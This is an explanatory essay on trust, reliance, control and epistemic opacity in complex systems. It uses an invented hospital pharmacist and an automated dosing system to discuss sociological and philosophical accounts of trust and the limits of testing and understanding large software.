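# Trust in complex systems that people cannot fully control

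## What are trust, reliance, control and opacity?

Trust means depending on someone or something while accepting that the dependence may end badly. Most research on it concerns trust between people. But people also depend on markets, hospitals, large software and scientific computation, which are often too big or too fast for their users to direct, inspect or even follow. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and psychologists have all asked whether people cope with such conditions by trusting, and whether "trust" is even the right word when people depend on a system rather than a person. These fields use similar but not identical terms, and one example is enough to explain the main ones.

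In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist has spent fifteen years calculating doses by hand from each patient's weight, age and kidney function, and signing the labels. The hospital has now bought an automated system from an outside supplier. It computes each dose from the patient's records and laboratory results and delivers a filled, labelled bag to her counter. She does not see the calculation, and the supplier will not let her inspect the software. She can still hold back a bag that looks wrong and read the patient's blood results the next morning. She now handles four hundred doses a day, up from sixty.

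When a pharmacist sends a bag up to the ward, she relies on the system. Reliance means acting on the supposition that someone or something will perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this account from the philosopher Richard Holton, who holds that a person who relies on an event only has to plan around its happening and may still have doubts. Pettit (2004) describes reliance on people in much the same way, but adds that someone who thinks good performance improbable is not relying on it. Feelings otherwise make no difference. A pharmacist who resents the system but sends its doses out relies on it exactly as much as a colleague who admires it. People can also rely on objects, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives a chair and the weather as examples.

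On most philosophical accounts, a person who trusts something relies on it, accepts being vulnerable, and has some further attitude towards it. Philosophers disagree about what that attitude is. One common test, due to Annette Baier, is that a person who trusts can be betrayed, while a person who merely relies can only be disappointed. By that test, it is far from obvious that the pharmacist trusts the software rather than the people who wrote, tested and bought it.

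Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is an attitude of the person who depends on it, so either can exist without the other. A system may deserve its user's trust in the first month, before she has come to trust it. A year later, she may still trust it after a careless update has made it untrustworthy.

Control is the ability to direct a process and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) distinguishes control that aims to prevent mistakes from control that limits their damage. If the supplier let the pharmacist set a maximum dose for each drug, she would have some preventive control. She exercises corrective control when she holds back a suspicious bag. Monitoring is the part of control that involves observing a process or its results to detect failures. It can be a weak part because the results may come late, as when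 the morning's blood results concern a dose the patient has already had. The pharmacist has lost the power to direct the calculation, but she can still veto a bag and see the results after a delay. Most cases of "losing control" are partial in this way, so it usually helps to ask which part has been lost.

She also cannot follow how the system reaches its number, which is what people mean by calling it opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process, roughly, as opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. Opacity therefore depends on the person. The supplier's engineers may understand parts of the software that the pharmacist has never seen. Some of her ignorance would disappear if the supplier gave her the files, but some might remain however long she studied them. Opacity and lack of control often occur together, but either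 can occur without the other. She can stop a bag whose dose she cannot explain, and a hospital could forbid her to depart from a simple formula that she understands perfectly.

### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

A definition from management research seems at first to fit her situation closely. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. The first party is willing because it expects the other to do a particular thing that matters to it, and this willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

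Being vulnerable, for them, means having something important to lose. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable, and a person takes a risk only when she acts on that willingness. They call this behaviour "risk taking in relationship". In their model, a person acts if her trust in the other party is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation, where that risk excludes her view of the party itself. So the pharmacist might trust the supplier to the same degree all day, but send out its vitamin doses unchecked and hold its chemotherapy doses for a second opinion because the stakes are higher.

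This definition places trust before reliance, whereas the philosophers' formula treats trust as a kind of reliance. Under that formula, the pharmacist does not trust while she is on holiday. For Mayer and colleagues she still does, because she would still be willing to be vulnerable. The difference matters mostly for measurement. They propose measuring trust by asking people how willing they are to be vulnerable, and risk-taking by observing what people do. The two methods may give different results for the same pharmacist.

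Their definition of trust includes control because controls can produce behavior that looks like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful manager will punish the colleague for any harm done to him. The employee looks trusting, but he perceives hardly any risk. Predictability can also be misleading evidence of trust. A superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, and nobody will risk bringing her any. Someone else may behave well and predictably only because strong controls are in force, and people might be unwilling to be vulnerable to him without them. To identify trust, one has to imagine the controls removed and see whether any willingness to be vulnerable remains.

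Suppose the hospital gave the pharmacist an assistant who recalculated every dose and stopped any that did not match. Her calm in sending out the bags would not be evidence that she trusted the system, because the assistant would catch nearly every wrong dose. If she were still willing to send the bags after the assistant left, that willingness would be what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust.

But "irrespective of" is a weaker condition than "without". A person may be able to check and still trust, so long as her willingness does not depend on that ability. The economist Partha Dasgupta made the lack of monitoring a requirement. *The Value of Trust* (Simpson, 2023) quotes his definition, in which trust concerns expectations about what others will do when one has to choose one's own action before one can monitor theirs. By Dasgupta's standard, the pharmacist's decision is a matter of trust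 because the blood results come late. By the standard of Mayer and colleagues, she could be trusting even if she were able to inspect the whole calculation and never did. The weaker condition seems better, because people sometimes choose not to check on others, even when they could, out of respect for them, and it would be odd to deny that they trust.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who trusts a driver to go straight home and then secretly follows the car all the way seems to have stopped trusting, although negligible monitoring plausibly leaves trust intact. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, start from the observation that scholars have traditionally treated trust and monitoring as opposites. Mayer and colleagues partly share this view, since they count monitoring as evidence that a person is *not* taking a risk. A pharmacist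 who reads every blood result would then score lower on risk-taking than one who reads one in fifty. It is hard to say at what point between the two she would stop trusting, and the definition does not settle it.

The definition also fits the pharmacist less well than it first appears to, because Mayer and colleagues restrict it to an identifiable party whom the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition". They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Saying that he trusts the meteorologists does not help, because they forecast the weather but do not control it. On a strict reading, then, the pharmacist takes a risk on the software and trusts, if anyone, the supplier. The supplier has more control than the meteorologists do, because it wrote the software and can change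 it. Mayer and colleagues also leave trust in whole social systems outside their model. Anyone who applies the definition to a dosing system is extending it and should justify doing so.

The same difficulty arises with Mayer and colleagues' account of what makes a party trustworthy. They name ability, benevolence and integrity, as perceived by the trusting person, and treat each as a matter of degree. The supplier can have more or less of all three. It may know its pharmacology, care about the hospital beyond the profit on the contract, and keep to principles that the pharmacist accepts, such as admitting faults. The software can have ability, in the sense of getting doses right, but it is much less clear what its benevolence would be. Ability also depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues point out that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until one adds what for. A supplier with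 an excellent record on antibiotics for adults may have almost no record on premature infants.

### Function, concept and justification

Arguments about trust in systems tend to mix up three questions: why people trust, what trust is, and when people should trust. Simpson distinguishes explaining trust from justifying it, and separates both from the long philosophical debate over what kind of attitude trust is.

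Asking why people trust can mean asking what trust does for them or what causes it. Simpson calls trust an "agency multiplier" because people who trust get more done than they could alone, and often more than they could by threatening or deceiving others into being reliable. The pharmacist, for example, gets four hundred doses out instead of sixty. Reliance alone would bring her most of that gain, since a resentful pharmacist who sent the same bags would serve the same patients. Trust also lets her stop spending effort on checks and enforcement, which Simpson counts among the main savings. Mayer and colleagues suggest a cause, which is that people differ in a stable propensity to trust that matters most before they know anything about the other party. That might explain why a new colleague trusts the system on his first morning, but it doesn't give him a reason to.

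The pharmacist may rely on the system without trusting it. Suppose the hospital has made the system compulsory. She thinks it is usually right but worse at the job than she was, and she sends out its doses because the alternative is to resign. She relies on the system and is vulnerable to it, but Mayer and colleagues expressly allow that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate without trust, and hers looks like such a case. Simpson doubts that the question of what trust is has a single answer, since speakers stretch the word to fit many situations, and he would rather start from the ways in which trust matters to people. That is a reasonable warning against fighting over the word, but the distinction still matters because a hospital that mistook her compliance for trust would misread what she thinks of the system.

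The question of justification is when people should trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational (for instance, because it rests on good evidence), from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. If the pharmacist trusted the system after carefully studying the supplier's test records, but the supplier had skilfully forged them, her trust was justified but not well-grounded. Her colleague trusted the system because he liked the sales representative. Even if the system had been excellent, which would have made his trust well-grounded, it would not have been justified. The encyclopedia also describes a further condition, plausibility, which means that the circumstances must allow trust to exist at all. If only agents can be trusted, then trust in the software is not plausible, however good its record, and we have to settle what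 trust is before we ask when it is justified.

Her inability to check the doses shows at most how trusting the system would help her. It is not evidence that the doses are right, because the bags would leave her counter just as smoothly if one in ten of them were wrong. The most common mistake in moving between these questions is to reason that because she cannot check the doses, she has to trust the system, and that she is therefore right to trust it.

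However, the good that trust does can sometimes help to justify it. Parents lend a teenager the car, while suspecting that he may abuse their trust, because they hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. In a case that Simpson takes from Holton, a shopkeeper lets a man convicted of petty theft work the till, because the man will stay shut out of society if everyone refuses him. But these cases depend on a person who can respond to being trusted. The dosing software will compute the same number whether or not the pharmacist trusts it. This kind of justification therefore seems unavailable for trust in the software, though it may be available for trust in its engineers. That leaves the pharmacist with Simpson's main thesis, that trust should normally follow the evidence.

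Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness that holds irrespective of monitoring. Another mistake is to read this definition as advice and conclude that a trusting pharmacist should stop reading the blood results. In their model, even a very willing person holds back when the risk is greater.

The questions constrain one another in one respect. Simpson notes that reasons that justify trust must plausibly be available to human beings as they are, in the societies they live in. A rule that the pharmacist may trust the system only after reading and understanding every line of its code would never let her trust it, and with four hundred bags a day on the counter, she needs a standard she can meet.

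## Why does losing direct control call for trust?

While the pharmacist worked out the doses herself, she had little occasion to ask whether she trusted the process. The question arose when the hospital gave the calculation to a machine. A number of sociologists and philosophers think that this is the usual pattern, and that people who still depend on something they no longer control need trust in order to go on acting. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

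1. To act, people need expectations about what will happen.
2. A complex system can produce more outcomes than anyone can predict or prevent in the time available.
3. Someone who depends on such a system must therefore stay out of it, regain control, hedge against its failures, simplify it, or act as if some of the possible failures will not occur.
4. The first four options cost too much to deal with every possible failure, so people take the fifth with whatever remains, and taking it amounts to trusting.

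The first premise comes mainly from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose short book on trust came out in 1968. In *Trust and Power*, Luhmann says that someone with no trust at all could not even get out of bed. Such a person could not be sensibly suspicious either, because anyone who takes precautions against one danger has to rely on other things staying the same. If the pharmacist doubts the software and uses her calculator instead, she assumes that the calculator works and that the chart gives the patient's true weight.

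For the second premise, Luhmann describes the world as complex because it holds more possibilities than any person or organisation can respond to. If twenty parts of the dosing system can each work or fail, they can combine in 2^20 ways, which is over a million. The pharmacist only needs to know whether the dose is right, but even working that out takes too long. If she needs five minutes to calculate a dose by hand, her old sixty doses took five hours a day, and four hundred would take more than thirty-three. Better science would not remove the problem. Lewis and Weigert argue in *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985) that even in a fully deterministic world, people would lack the time and resources to predict and control everything.

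That leaves her with the five options. She could refuse to use the system, and most of the day's patients would have to wait. She could regain some control by recalculating the doses she has time for, or hedge by keeping antidotes on the ward. The hospital could simplify the system by restricting it to a dozen drugs with standard doses, but would lose much of what it had paid for. A sensible hospital would do a little of each. Some risk would remain, such as an error in a dose that nobody rechecked and no antidote could reverse. When she sends that dose to the ward, she trusts the system, acting as if the dose were correct.

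People who want the benefits of a complex system will therefore leave some of its possible failures unexamined, though it does not follow that they must trust any particular system. The number of failures they leave unexamined depends on how much they are willing to put into the other four options.

### Between knowledge and ignorance

The sociologist Georg Simmel made much of this argument some sixty years before Luhmann. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), he contrasts people in small communities, who could fairly easily survey and control what they lived on, with people in modern societies, whose lives rest on "a thousand presuppositions" that they can never trace back and verify. Most scientists, for example, must rely on countless results from other scientists that they cannot check directly. Simmel compares this to an economy that runs on credit. He infers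 that lying does far more damage in modern societies than in small communities, because people base more of their decisions on what others tell them.

He describes trust (his translator writes "confidence") as a hypothesis about someone's future conduct that is sure enough to act on. It lies between knowing and not knowing a person, since trust needs some knowledge as a basis but would be unnecessary with complete knowledge. On this view, the pharmacist's loss of control matters because she lost knowledge with it. She used to know how each dose had come about, and now she knows only the system's record and the supplier's reputation. The problem does not arise when people lose no knowledge or never needed control to get it. An astronomer, for example, cannot control an eclipse but does not need to trust it, because he can calculate when it will come.

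Simmel was writing about people, though. He says modern life depends on "faith in the honor of others", and that a person, unlike any other object of knowledge, can choose to reveal or hide the truth about himself. Like the definition from Mayer and colleagues, his account therefore fits the supplier better than the software.

Drawing on Simmel and Luhmann, Lewis and Weigert compare trust with prediction. Someone who predicts gathers information about causes and works out which futures are likely enough to plan for. Someone who trusts treats the probability of most possible events as zero for practical purposes, and so narrows the future to a manageable set of possibilities much faster. Luhmann's phrase, which his editors Morgner and King single out, is that people "prune the future". Lewis and Weigert call trust a "functional alternative" to rational prediction, meaning that it solves the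 same problem by other means. Distrust is another alternative, since a suspicious person also has a simple plan, which is to watch, check and call on safeguards. But checking takes a lot of effort, and because no safeguard is foolproof, Lewis and Weigert think that even the suspicious person eventually relies on some kind of trust.

A person can rely on a system without treating its failure as impossible. A colleague of the pharmacist's might send out every bag while running through everything that could be wrong with it. He relies on the system, but he has not simplified anything. The argument from complexity explains why most people would not want to live like that. It resembles the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's claim that limited minds have to stop questioning some of what they depend on.

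The argument so far does less to explain the kind of trust that someone can betray. Lewis and Weigert think that trust normally involves both emotion and reasoning, and that a person with no feeling in the matter is merely predicting. They classify trust by how much of each it involves. A lot of both is what they call ideological trust, and a little of both is "mundane, routine trust", which probably describes the pharmacist's trust on an ordinary afternoon. But they also report Luhmann's view that trust in systems mostly lacks the emotional bond between friends or spouses, and depends instead on the appearance that everything is in order. By their scheme, then, trust in a dosing system is close to prediction, and the argument doesn't require it to involve more emotion.

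The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of extracts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she argues that people need trust because "all guarantees are incomplete". Auditors scrutinise accounts, examiners mark students and the police investigate crimes, but one can ask whether each of them is trustworthy, and the same question applies to anyone appointed to check them.

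This would hold even if the system were simple. A hospital that replaced its software with a printed table of doses would still depend on whoever typed the table. However, O'Neill's regress shows only that some trust remains at the end of the chain, and very little may remain for a short table that anyone can compare with a textbook. Complexity and the shortage of time explain why so much remains in large systems.

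Neither argument covers how a person gets from incomplete grounds to a settled expectation. The sociologist Guido Möllering thinks most research on trust misses this step. In *The Leap of Faith* (2006), he uses the example of film crews, drawn from a study by Meyerson, Weick and Kramer. Specialists who may never have met start working together at once, as though they had long trusted one another. They have reasons for this, since each person's reputation depends on how the film turns out. They have routines, because everyone knows roughly what a camera operator does. They can also build trust in small steps, which happens quickly when people work together all day. But none of this guarantees that a colleague will do the job. They deal with the remaining doubt through what Möllering calls "suspension", treating the uncertainty as if it had been resolved in their favour.

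A sceptic might reply that people can simply place a bet. The sociologist James Coleman held a view of this kind, which Frederiksen (2017), in the Wiley-Blackwell *Encyclopedia of Social Theory*, summarises. For Coleman, a person has reason to trust when the odds of good performance exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If *p* is the probability of good performance, *L* the loss and *G* the gain, the condition is

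*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*.

Suppose that a wrong dose does 500 times as much harm as a right dose does good. The pharmacist should then send the bag only if the odds that the dose is right are better than 500 to 1. A system that gets 999 doses in 1,000 right meets that threshold, with odds of 999 to 1, but one that gets only 99 in 100 right does not, with odds of 99 to 1. When she has good figures for the error rate, she can decide without suspending her doubts, because she can send the bag while keeping in mind that one dose in 1,000 is wrong.

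Möllering accepts that trust isn't needed to explain a decision when the problem is well structured and the values are known. On his account, the pharmacist needs trust when an update has just changed the software and she cannot tell which of the two error rates now applies, because the formula gives opposite answers for the two rates. This distinction seems reasonable, but it makes suspension mainly a name for whatever people do when they can no longer calculate. Möllering admits that the notion is vague when he introduces it, and Simmel found the same element of faith "hard to describe".

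### Confidence and trust

In his book, Luhmann used "trust" in the broadest sense, for any confidence in one's own expectations. Twenty years later, in the essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first published in 1988), he split this meaning in two and called the ordinary case confidence. People expect politicians to try to avoid war and cars to stay on the road, and they leave the house every morning without a weapon. They could be wrong about any of this, but they do not consider acting differently.

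Trust, in the later sense, involves a choice. Someone who buys a used car that may turn out to be a lemon, or leaves a new babysitter alone in the apartment, can avoid the risk only by giving up the car or the evening out. Trust differs from confidence in how people respond to disappointment, even when disappointment is equally likely. A person whose confidence fails blames something outside, while a person whose trust fails may also have to regret a choice.

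The same relationship can involve confidence or trust, depending on how people see their situation. Luhmann says that a patient can see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable, which calls for confidence in the medical system, or as a risky decision, which calls for trust. People need confidence in money to accept it every day without deciding to, but they also need trust when they save it or choose an investment. In the hospital, the managers who picked this dosing system over others trusted it. A patient who never wonders where the number on the bag came from has confidence in the system. The pharmacist can refuse to send the bag, so if she sends it willingly, she trusts the system.

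Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the potential damage may be greater than the advantage. Otherwise, he says, people would simply calculate rationally and go ahead because the risk was acceptable. The babysitter example fits, since an evening out is worth much less than what could go wrong. But a large loss does not by itself prevent calculation. The pharmacist in the example above could still work out whether to send the bag, although the loss was 500 times the gain, because she knew the error rate. Not knowing the odds seems to be the real obstacle to calculation. Luhmann also puts the condition another way, that a bad outcome would make the person regret having acted. This version works better because it doesn't depend on comparing the loss with the gain.

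Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust is a problem for the argument that losing control calls for trust. He writes that taking part in the economy or in politics requires "confidence, but not trust", because nobody decides whether to opt in. People who dislike such a system can only be unhappy and complain. Yet no individual can direct these systems, so if the argument were right, they should be the clearest cases for trust.

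The conflict comes partly from how the word "trust" is used. The earlier, broad sense covered both confidence and trust, and ignoring possible failures describes a confident person at least as well as a trusting one. The confident person does not consider the five options, since she doesn't see that she has any.

The rest of the conflict concerns where in a system people still have choices. Luhmann adds that large systems also depend on trust, because people inside them must decide, for example, whether to invest or whether to seek treatment early. He suggests that as societies grow more complex, people may need more confidence to take part and more trust to make good use of the opportunities. The pharmacist's veto lets her decide about each bag, so it also gives her an occasion for trust. If the hospital took the veto away, she would have less control and, in Luhmann's sense, fewer occasions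 for trust. Partial loss of control therefore calls for trust, while someone who has lost every choice can only have confidence or lack it.

Luhmann thinks that declines in trust and confidence can also reinforce each other. When people lack trust, they withdraw from risky activities. They put off seeing a doctor or keep their money out of industry, as in his example of wealthy Brazilians who invested in superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians. Once people rule out whole kinds of activity, they have less reason for confidence in the system, and this loss of confidence makes them less willing to take the next risk. A lack of confidence on its own produces alienation, which may have no immediate effect on the system.

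He does not think the spiral is inevitable. Courts that reliably protect property can give people the security to take other risks, and someone with a low opinion of bureaucracy may still have an excellent doctor. The spiral can presumably also run upwards. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, suggests that once people have confidence in money, its use can spread, and its reliability then gives them confidence in other areas.

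All of this is a hypothesis, and Luhmann himself notes that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory. O'Neill's lectures also give some reason for caution about claiming that a spiral has begun. British pollsters were reporting widespread mistrust of hospital consultants at the time, but patients still wanted their operations and were cross about delays. People may say they trust a system less without withdrawing from it, and Luhmann's spiral requires withdrawal.

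### Need, resignation and hedging

The pharmacist's case showed that needing to trust a system is not evidence that it deserves trust. Luhmann anticipated this objection when he considered basing rules of conduct on the necessity of trust and dismissed the resulting principles as reversible and "of questionable value". O'Neill argues that people need to trust but must place their trust carefully, because con artists and forgers often get away with deceiving people.

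The objection is correct, but it counts against people who use the argument to justify trust, and neither Luhmann nor O'Neill does. The hospital needs evidence to tell an honest supplier from a swindler. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* describes one source, a well-conducted audit, which can reveal whether someone is trustworthy and so give other people a reason to trust or to refuse. Because people need trust, refusing it is not automatically the safe choice. A patient who distrusts every doctor and stays at home is also risking his health.

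Resignation is a more serious problem for the argument, because it casts doubt on the first premise. A patient with an infection that will certainly kill him if untreated may accept the bag on his drip even though he thinks it is as likely to be the wrong one as the right one. He expects only that it gives him a better chance than nothing. He has not dismissed the possibility of failure, and may think about it constantly. People can therefore act without expecting things to go well, as long as they expect the alternatives to go worse.

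A resigned patient looks the same from the outside as a patient who trusts. Lewis and Weigert say that, as far as behaviour goes, to trust is to act as if the uncertain actions of others were certain, and the resigned patient does this too. O'Neill rightly says that when people have no choice, their actions are equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. Their actions are better evidence when they do have a choice. People who seriously mistrust their tap water boil it, buy bottled water or use purification tablets. Most people in Britain did none of these things, so O'Neill thinks they trusted the water more than they told the pollsters.

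Defenders of the argument can answer that resignation is a poor long-term substitute for trust. The patient endures one course of treatment, but a pharmacist who felt the same resignation about four hundred bags a day would probably look for another job. Luhmann's account also leaves room for people who take part in a system while feeling alienated from it. These replies support only a weaker version of the argument, in which trust makes it easier to act without control and encourages people to take up opportunities they could refuse. They do not show that a system must have its users' trust because it is still running, since a hospital, a currency or a government can keep running for a long time when its users see no way out.

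Hedging raises a different difficulty, since it seems to let people act without trust even when they have a choice. A shopper will buy a washing machine from a stranger if the manufacturer offers a warranty. She doesn't have to think the machine is good, only that someone will replace it if it isn't. Lewis and Weigert still consider this trust, because the shopper counts on the company and the legal system behind it. Möllering likewise argues that institutions in general can substitute for trust between people, but that people then have to trust the institutions.

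Hedging is still useful. The shopper may find it much easier to judge whether a large company honours its warranties than whether this particular machine has a faulty bearing. But this kind of hedge works best when money can make good the loss. The hospital's insurer can compensate the family of a patient killed by a wrong dose, but the payment can't undo the death.

Redundancy can prevent the loss itself. Suppose the hospital bought a second dosing system from another supplier and released a bag only when both systems gave the same dose. The hospital makes 400 doses a day, or 146,000 a year, so if the first system gets one dose in a thousand wrong, it would produce 146 wrong doses a year on its own. If the second has the same error rate and the two fail independently, both will be wrong about the same bag roughly once in seven years. Even then, the two wrong doses might differ, which would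 reveal the mistake. With this check, the pharmacist could send out bags with hardly any trust in either supplier.

The calculation assumes that the two systems make errors independently, but both read the patient's weight from the same record. If a tenth of the first system's errors come from mistakes in those records, and the second system repeats them, the two will agree on about fifteen wrong doses a year. The second system means the pharmacist no longer has to trust the first supplier's arithmetic, but she still depends on whoever weighed the patient and whoever told the hospital that the two systems had nothing important in common.

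## Why are some systems beyond anyone's ability to follow?

A second dosing system would help the hospital catch wrong doses, but nobody would understand any better how either system calculates a dose. Even with the supplier's files, the pharmacist and the supplier's own engineers might be unable to follow parts of the process.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines epistemic opacity relative to a person and a time, so a process can stop being opaque to someone who learns what she was missing. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified.

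By "impossible" he means that people cannot know them in practice, not that knowing them would involve a contradiction. He thinks philosophers of science should ask what people can actually do, since a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting. In that sense, he considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque, to groups as well as to individuals. Specialists can divide up a long proof so that at least one person checks each part, but no team could work through every step of a large simulation.

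Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, restate both definitions by treating a computation as an argument for its result, with premises, steps and a conclusion. A person can fail to know such an argument because she lacks access to some steps, for instance if the machine discards them faster than she can record them. She can also have access to every step and be unable to survey them, which means checking that each is correct. Suppose the supplier switches on a log, and a single dose turns out to take ten million steps. The pharmacist now has access to all of them, but at one step a second she would need nearly four months without sleep to check one bag. (Their final wording joins the two failures with "and", but the argument leading up to it treats either as enough, which is the more sensible reading.)

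On one definition, a justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time, within limits that depend on who is checking. Without those limits the condition would be too weak, since a check lasting a billion years is still finite. For human beings, a process is essentially opaque when following it would take more time, memory or attention than a person has. Opacity also depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a computer's basic circuits can take their output as justified without working through them again, so a program that only prints a greeting need not be opaque to her.

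Humphreys partly blames the speed of computers. Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern machine is too fast to watch, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and logs. The pharmacist's four months are due to the number of steps, so a slower machine would not shorten them.

### Counting paths

The log records one run for one patient. To know what the system will do for other patients, someone would have to know about runs that have not happened yet.

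Suppose the dosing program branches at 300 points, each depending on a yes-or-no condition such as whether the patient is under two, and that any combination of results can occur. Each condition then doubles the number of possible paths through the program, just as each part doubled the number of combinations of working and failed parts. With 300 conditions, there are 2^300 paths, or about 2 × 10^90.

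A billion computers, each testing a billion paths a second, would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds to test every path, or roughly 5 × 10^54 times the age of the universe. Faster computers would hardly help, because doubling the speed of testing lets the supplier cover only one more question in the same time.

Two tests would be enough to take every branch in both directions, one answering yes to every question and the other answering no. But a fault may depend on a combination of answers. For example, neither test would catch a dose that is wrong only when the patient is under two, the record gives the weight in pounds, and there is no recent kidney result.

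Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that real software has about one two-way branch for every ten lines. A program of *M* lines with a branch every *N* lines has 2^(*M*/*N*) paths. A program with 300 branches would therefore have only about 3,000 lines, while almost all modern scientific software has more than 50,000. Climate models have over a million lines, and according to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), no individual scientist fully understands one. By the same formula, the number of paths through a million lines has about 30,000 digits.

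Symons and Horner put the practical limit of complete testing at about 10^8 paths, or 300 lines of code. (The thirty branches in a program of that length give just over a billion paths, so the limit should be nearer 270 lines, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) They consider several ways round it. Testers can sometimes run many tests in parallel, but not always. They can automate the tests, but the testing program is also software and needs testing itself. Adding code that checks for errors creates more paths. Designers can keep a program small, as they do for typical pacemakers, where an untested path might be fatal. Or they can leave untested the paths that should never matter, such as those an airbag controller would follow above 300 miles an hour.

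People usually deal with large numbers of cases by sampling, as when a factory tests some of its bulbs to estimate how many are faulty. Symons and Horner argue that sampling cannot reveal how errors are distributed in software, because branching violates the assumptions behind the statistics, and that only testing every path could. This seems too strong, because the hospital could draw a thousand of last year's orders at random, recalculate them by hand, and estimate how often the system gets orders like those wrong. But it would learn very little about paths that last year's orders never took, and orders from a new ward for premature babies might take those paths every day. Symons and Horner do allow that testers may be able to certify software for conditions identical to those of the tests.

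Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, compares the problem to one in all empirical science, where no finite number of observations proves a general law. The comparison is fair, but software is often a harder case. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will normally hold fifteen, but a program that gives the right dose at 10 kilograms and at 20 may give the wrong one at 15, because a branch sends that weight to different instructions.

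### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A system can be opaque for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who separates corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The pharmacist faces all of them. A contract clause could end the supplier's secrecy, but she can't read code, so she would still need training or a programmer. Even then, the code would have a million lines, too many for one person to check.

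COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because a company owns it. Its documentation suggests that it is simple enough to follow, so disclosing how it works might be enough. Other systems are hard to follow because they change often. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers who retrain a system every few weeks may replace it before anyone can finish reviewing it. Reviewers would then need the developers to retrain it less often.

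Creel considers skilled people who have a system's files and still find it opaque. They may not know the algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the code carries it out. Or they may know both but not what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. A doctor might know that a dosing system multiplies a drug's standard dose by the patient's weight and reduces it for poor kidney function, but not how the code does this. An engineer who had mastered the code would not know from the code alone that one patient got a double dose because somebody typed his weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

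Creel's examples need different remedies. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found previously unknown coding errors. Cosmic rays can corrupt data from balloon-borne telescopes by flipping individual bits in their electronics. Reading the code would not reveal these flips, so the engineers use circuits that detect and repair them. A patient person could trace every number through a small neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, and still not see why it classified an image correctly.

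Climate scientists have a similar difficulty. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who calls climate models opaque to some degree because the people who build them do not always know which features explain their successes and failures. This opacity concerns explanation, so it could remain even if somebody had checked all the steps that, in Humphreys' kind of opacity, nobody can check.

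The difficulty comes partly from how people build the models. A climate model joins smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. Programmers often get these to work together with local fixes that have no theoretical justification, which Creel, following Lenhard and Winsberg, calls kludges. If a fix to the cloud model cancels an error in the ocean model, the climate model may reproduce past temperatures for the wrong reasons, and its success is then weaker evidence that its projections for a warmer world are right. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, conclude that evidence tends to bear on such a model as a whole, which makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to understand the model part by part.

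*Fixing High-ECS Models* discusses the trouble developers recently had finding out why some of the newest climate models gave too high a value for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Tracing such errors is probably not impossible, though. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, draws general strategies from several cases of error diagnosis, so modellers can make at least some progress without understanding everything.

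### Can good engineering remove opacity?

Kludges are also bad engineering. According to Durán and Formanek, the philosopher Julian Newman thinks opacity in general is a symptom of modellers' failure to adopt sound engineering practices, and claims that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". Good programmers divide software into modules, each with a limited job and a clear boundary, which makes errors less likely and easier to find and correct.

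A program can have too many paths to test and still be easy to understand. For example, a program might read 300 yes-or-no answers from a questionnaire and add one to a total for each yes. It branches 300 times, so it has 2^300 paths, and nobody will ever test them all. But it is easy to see that the program counts the yeses, because each branch does the same simple thing and none affects another. People can sometimes understand a program without going through its paths, much as mathematicians can prove a statement about every whole number without trying each one.

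Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also makes systems opaque. They cite Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute, who describe "information hiding", in which a programmer conceals details that matter at a lower level of the system so that people working at a higher level can ignore them. The details still affect the result. Creel gives the example of ready-made integration functions in the programming language Python. A function may accept a type of data that it does not handle as the programmer expects, and return a plausible number without warning. The programmer could study her own code for days without finding the error, because it comes from a mismatch between her assumptions and someone else's code.

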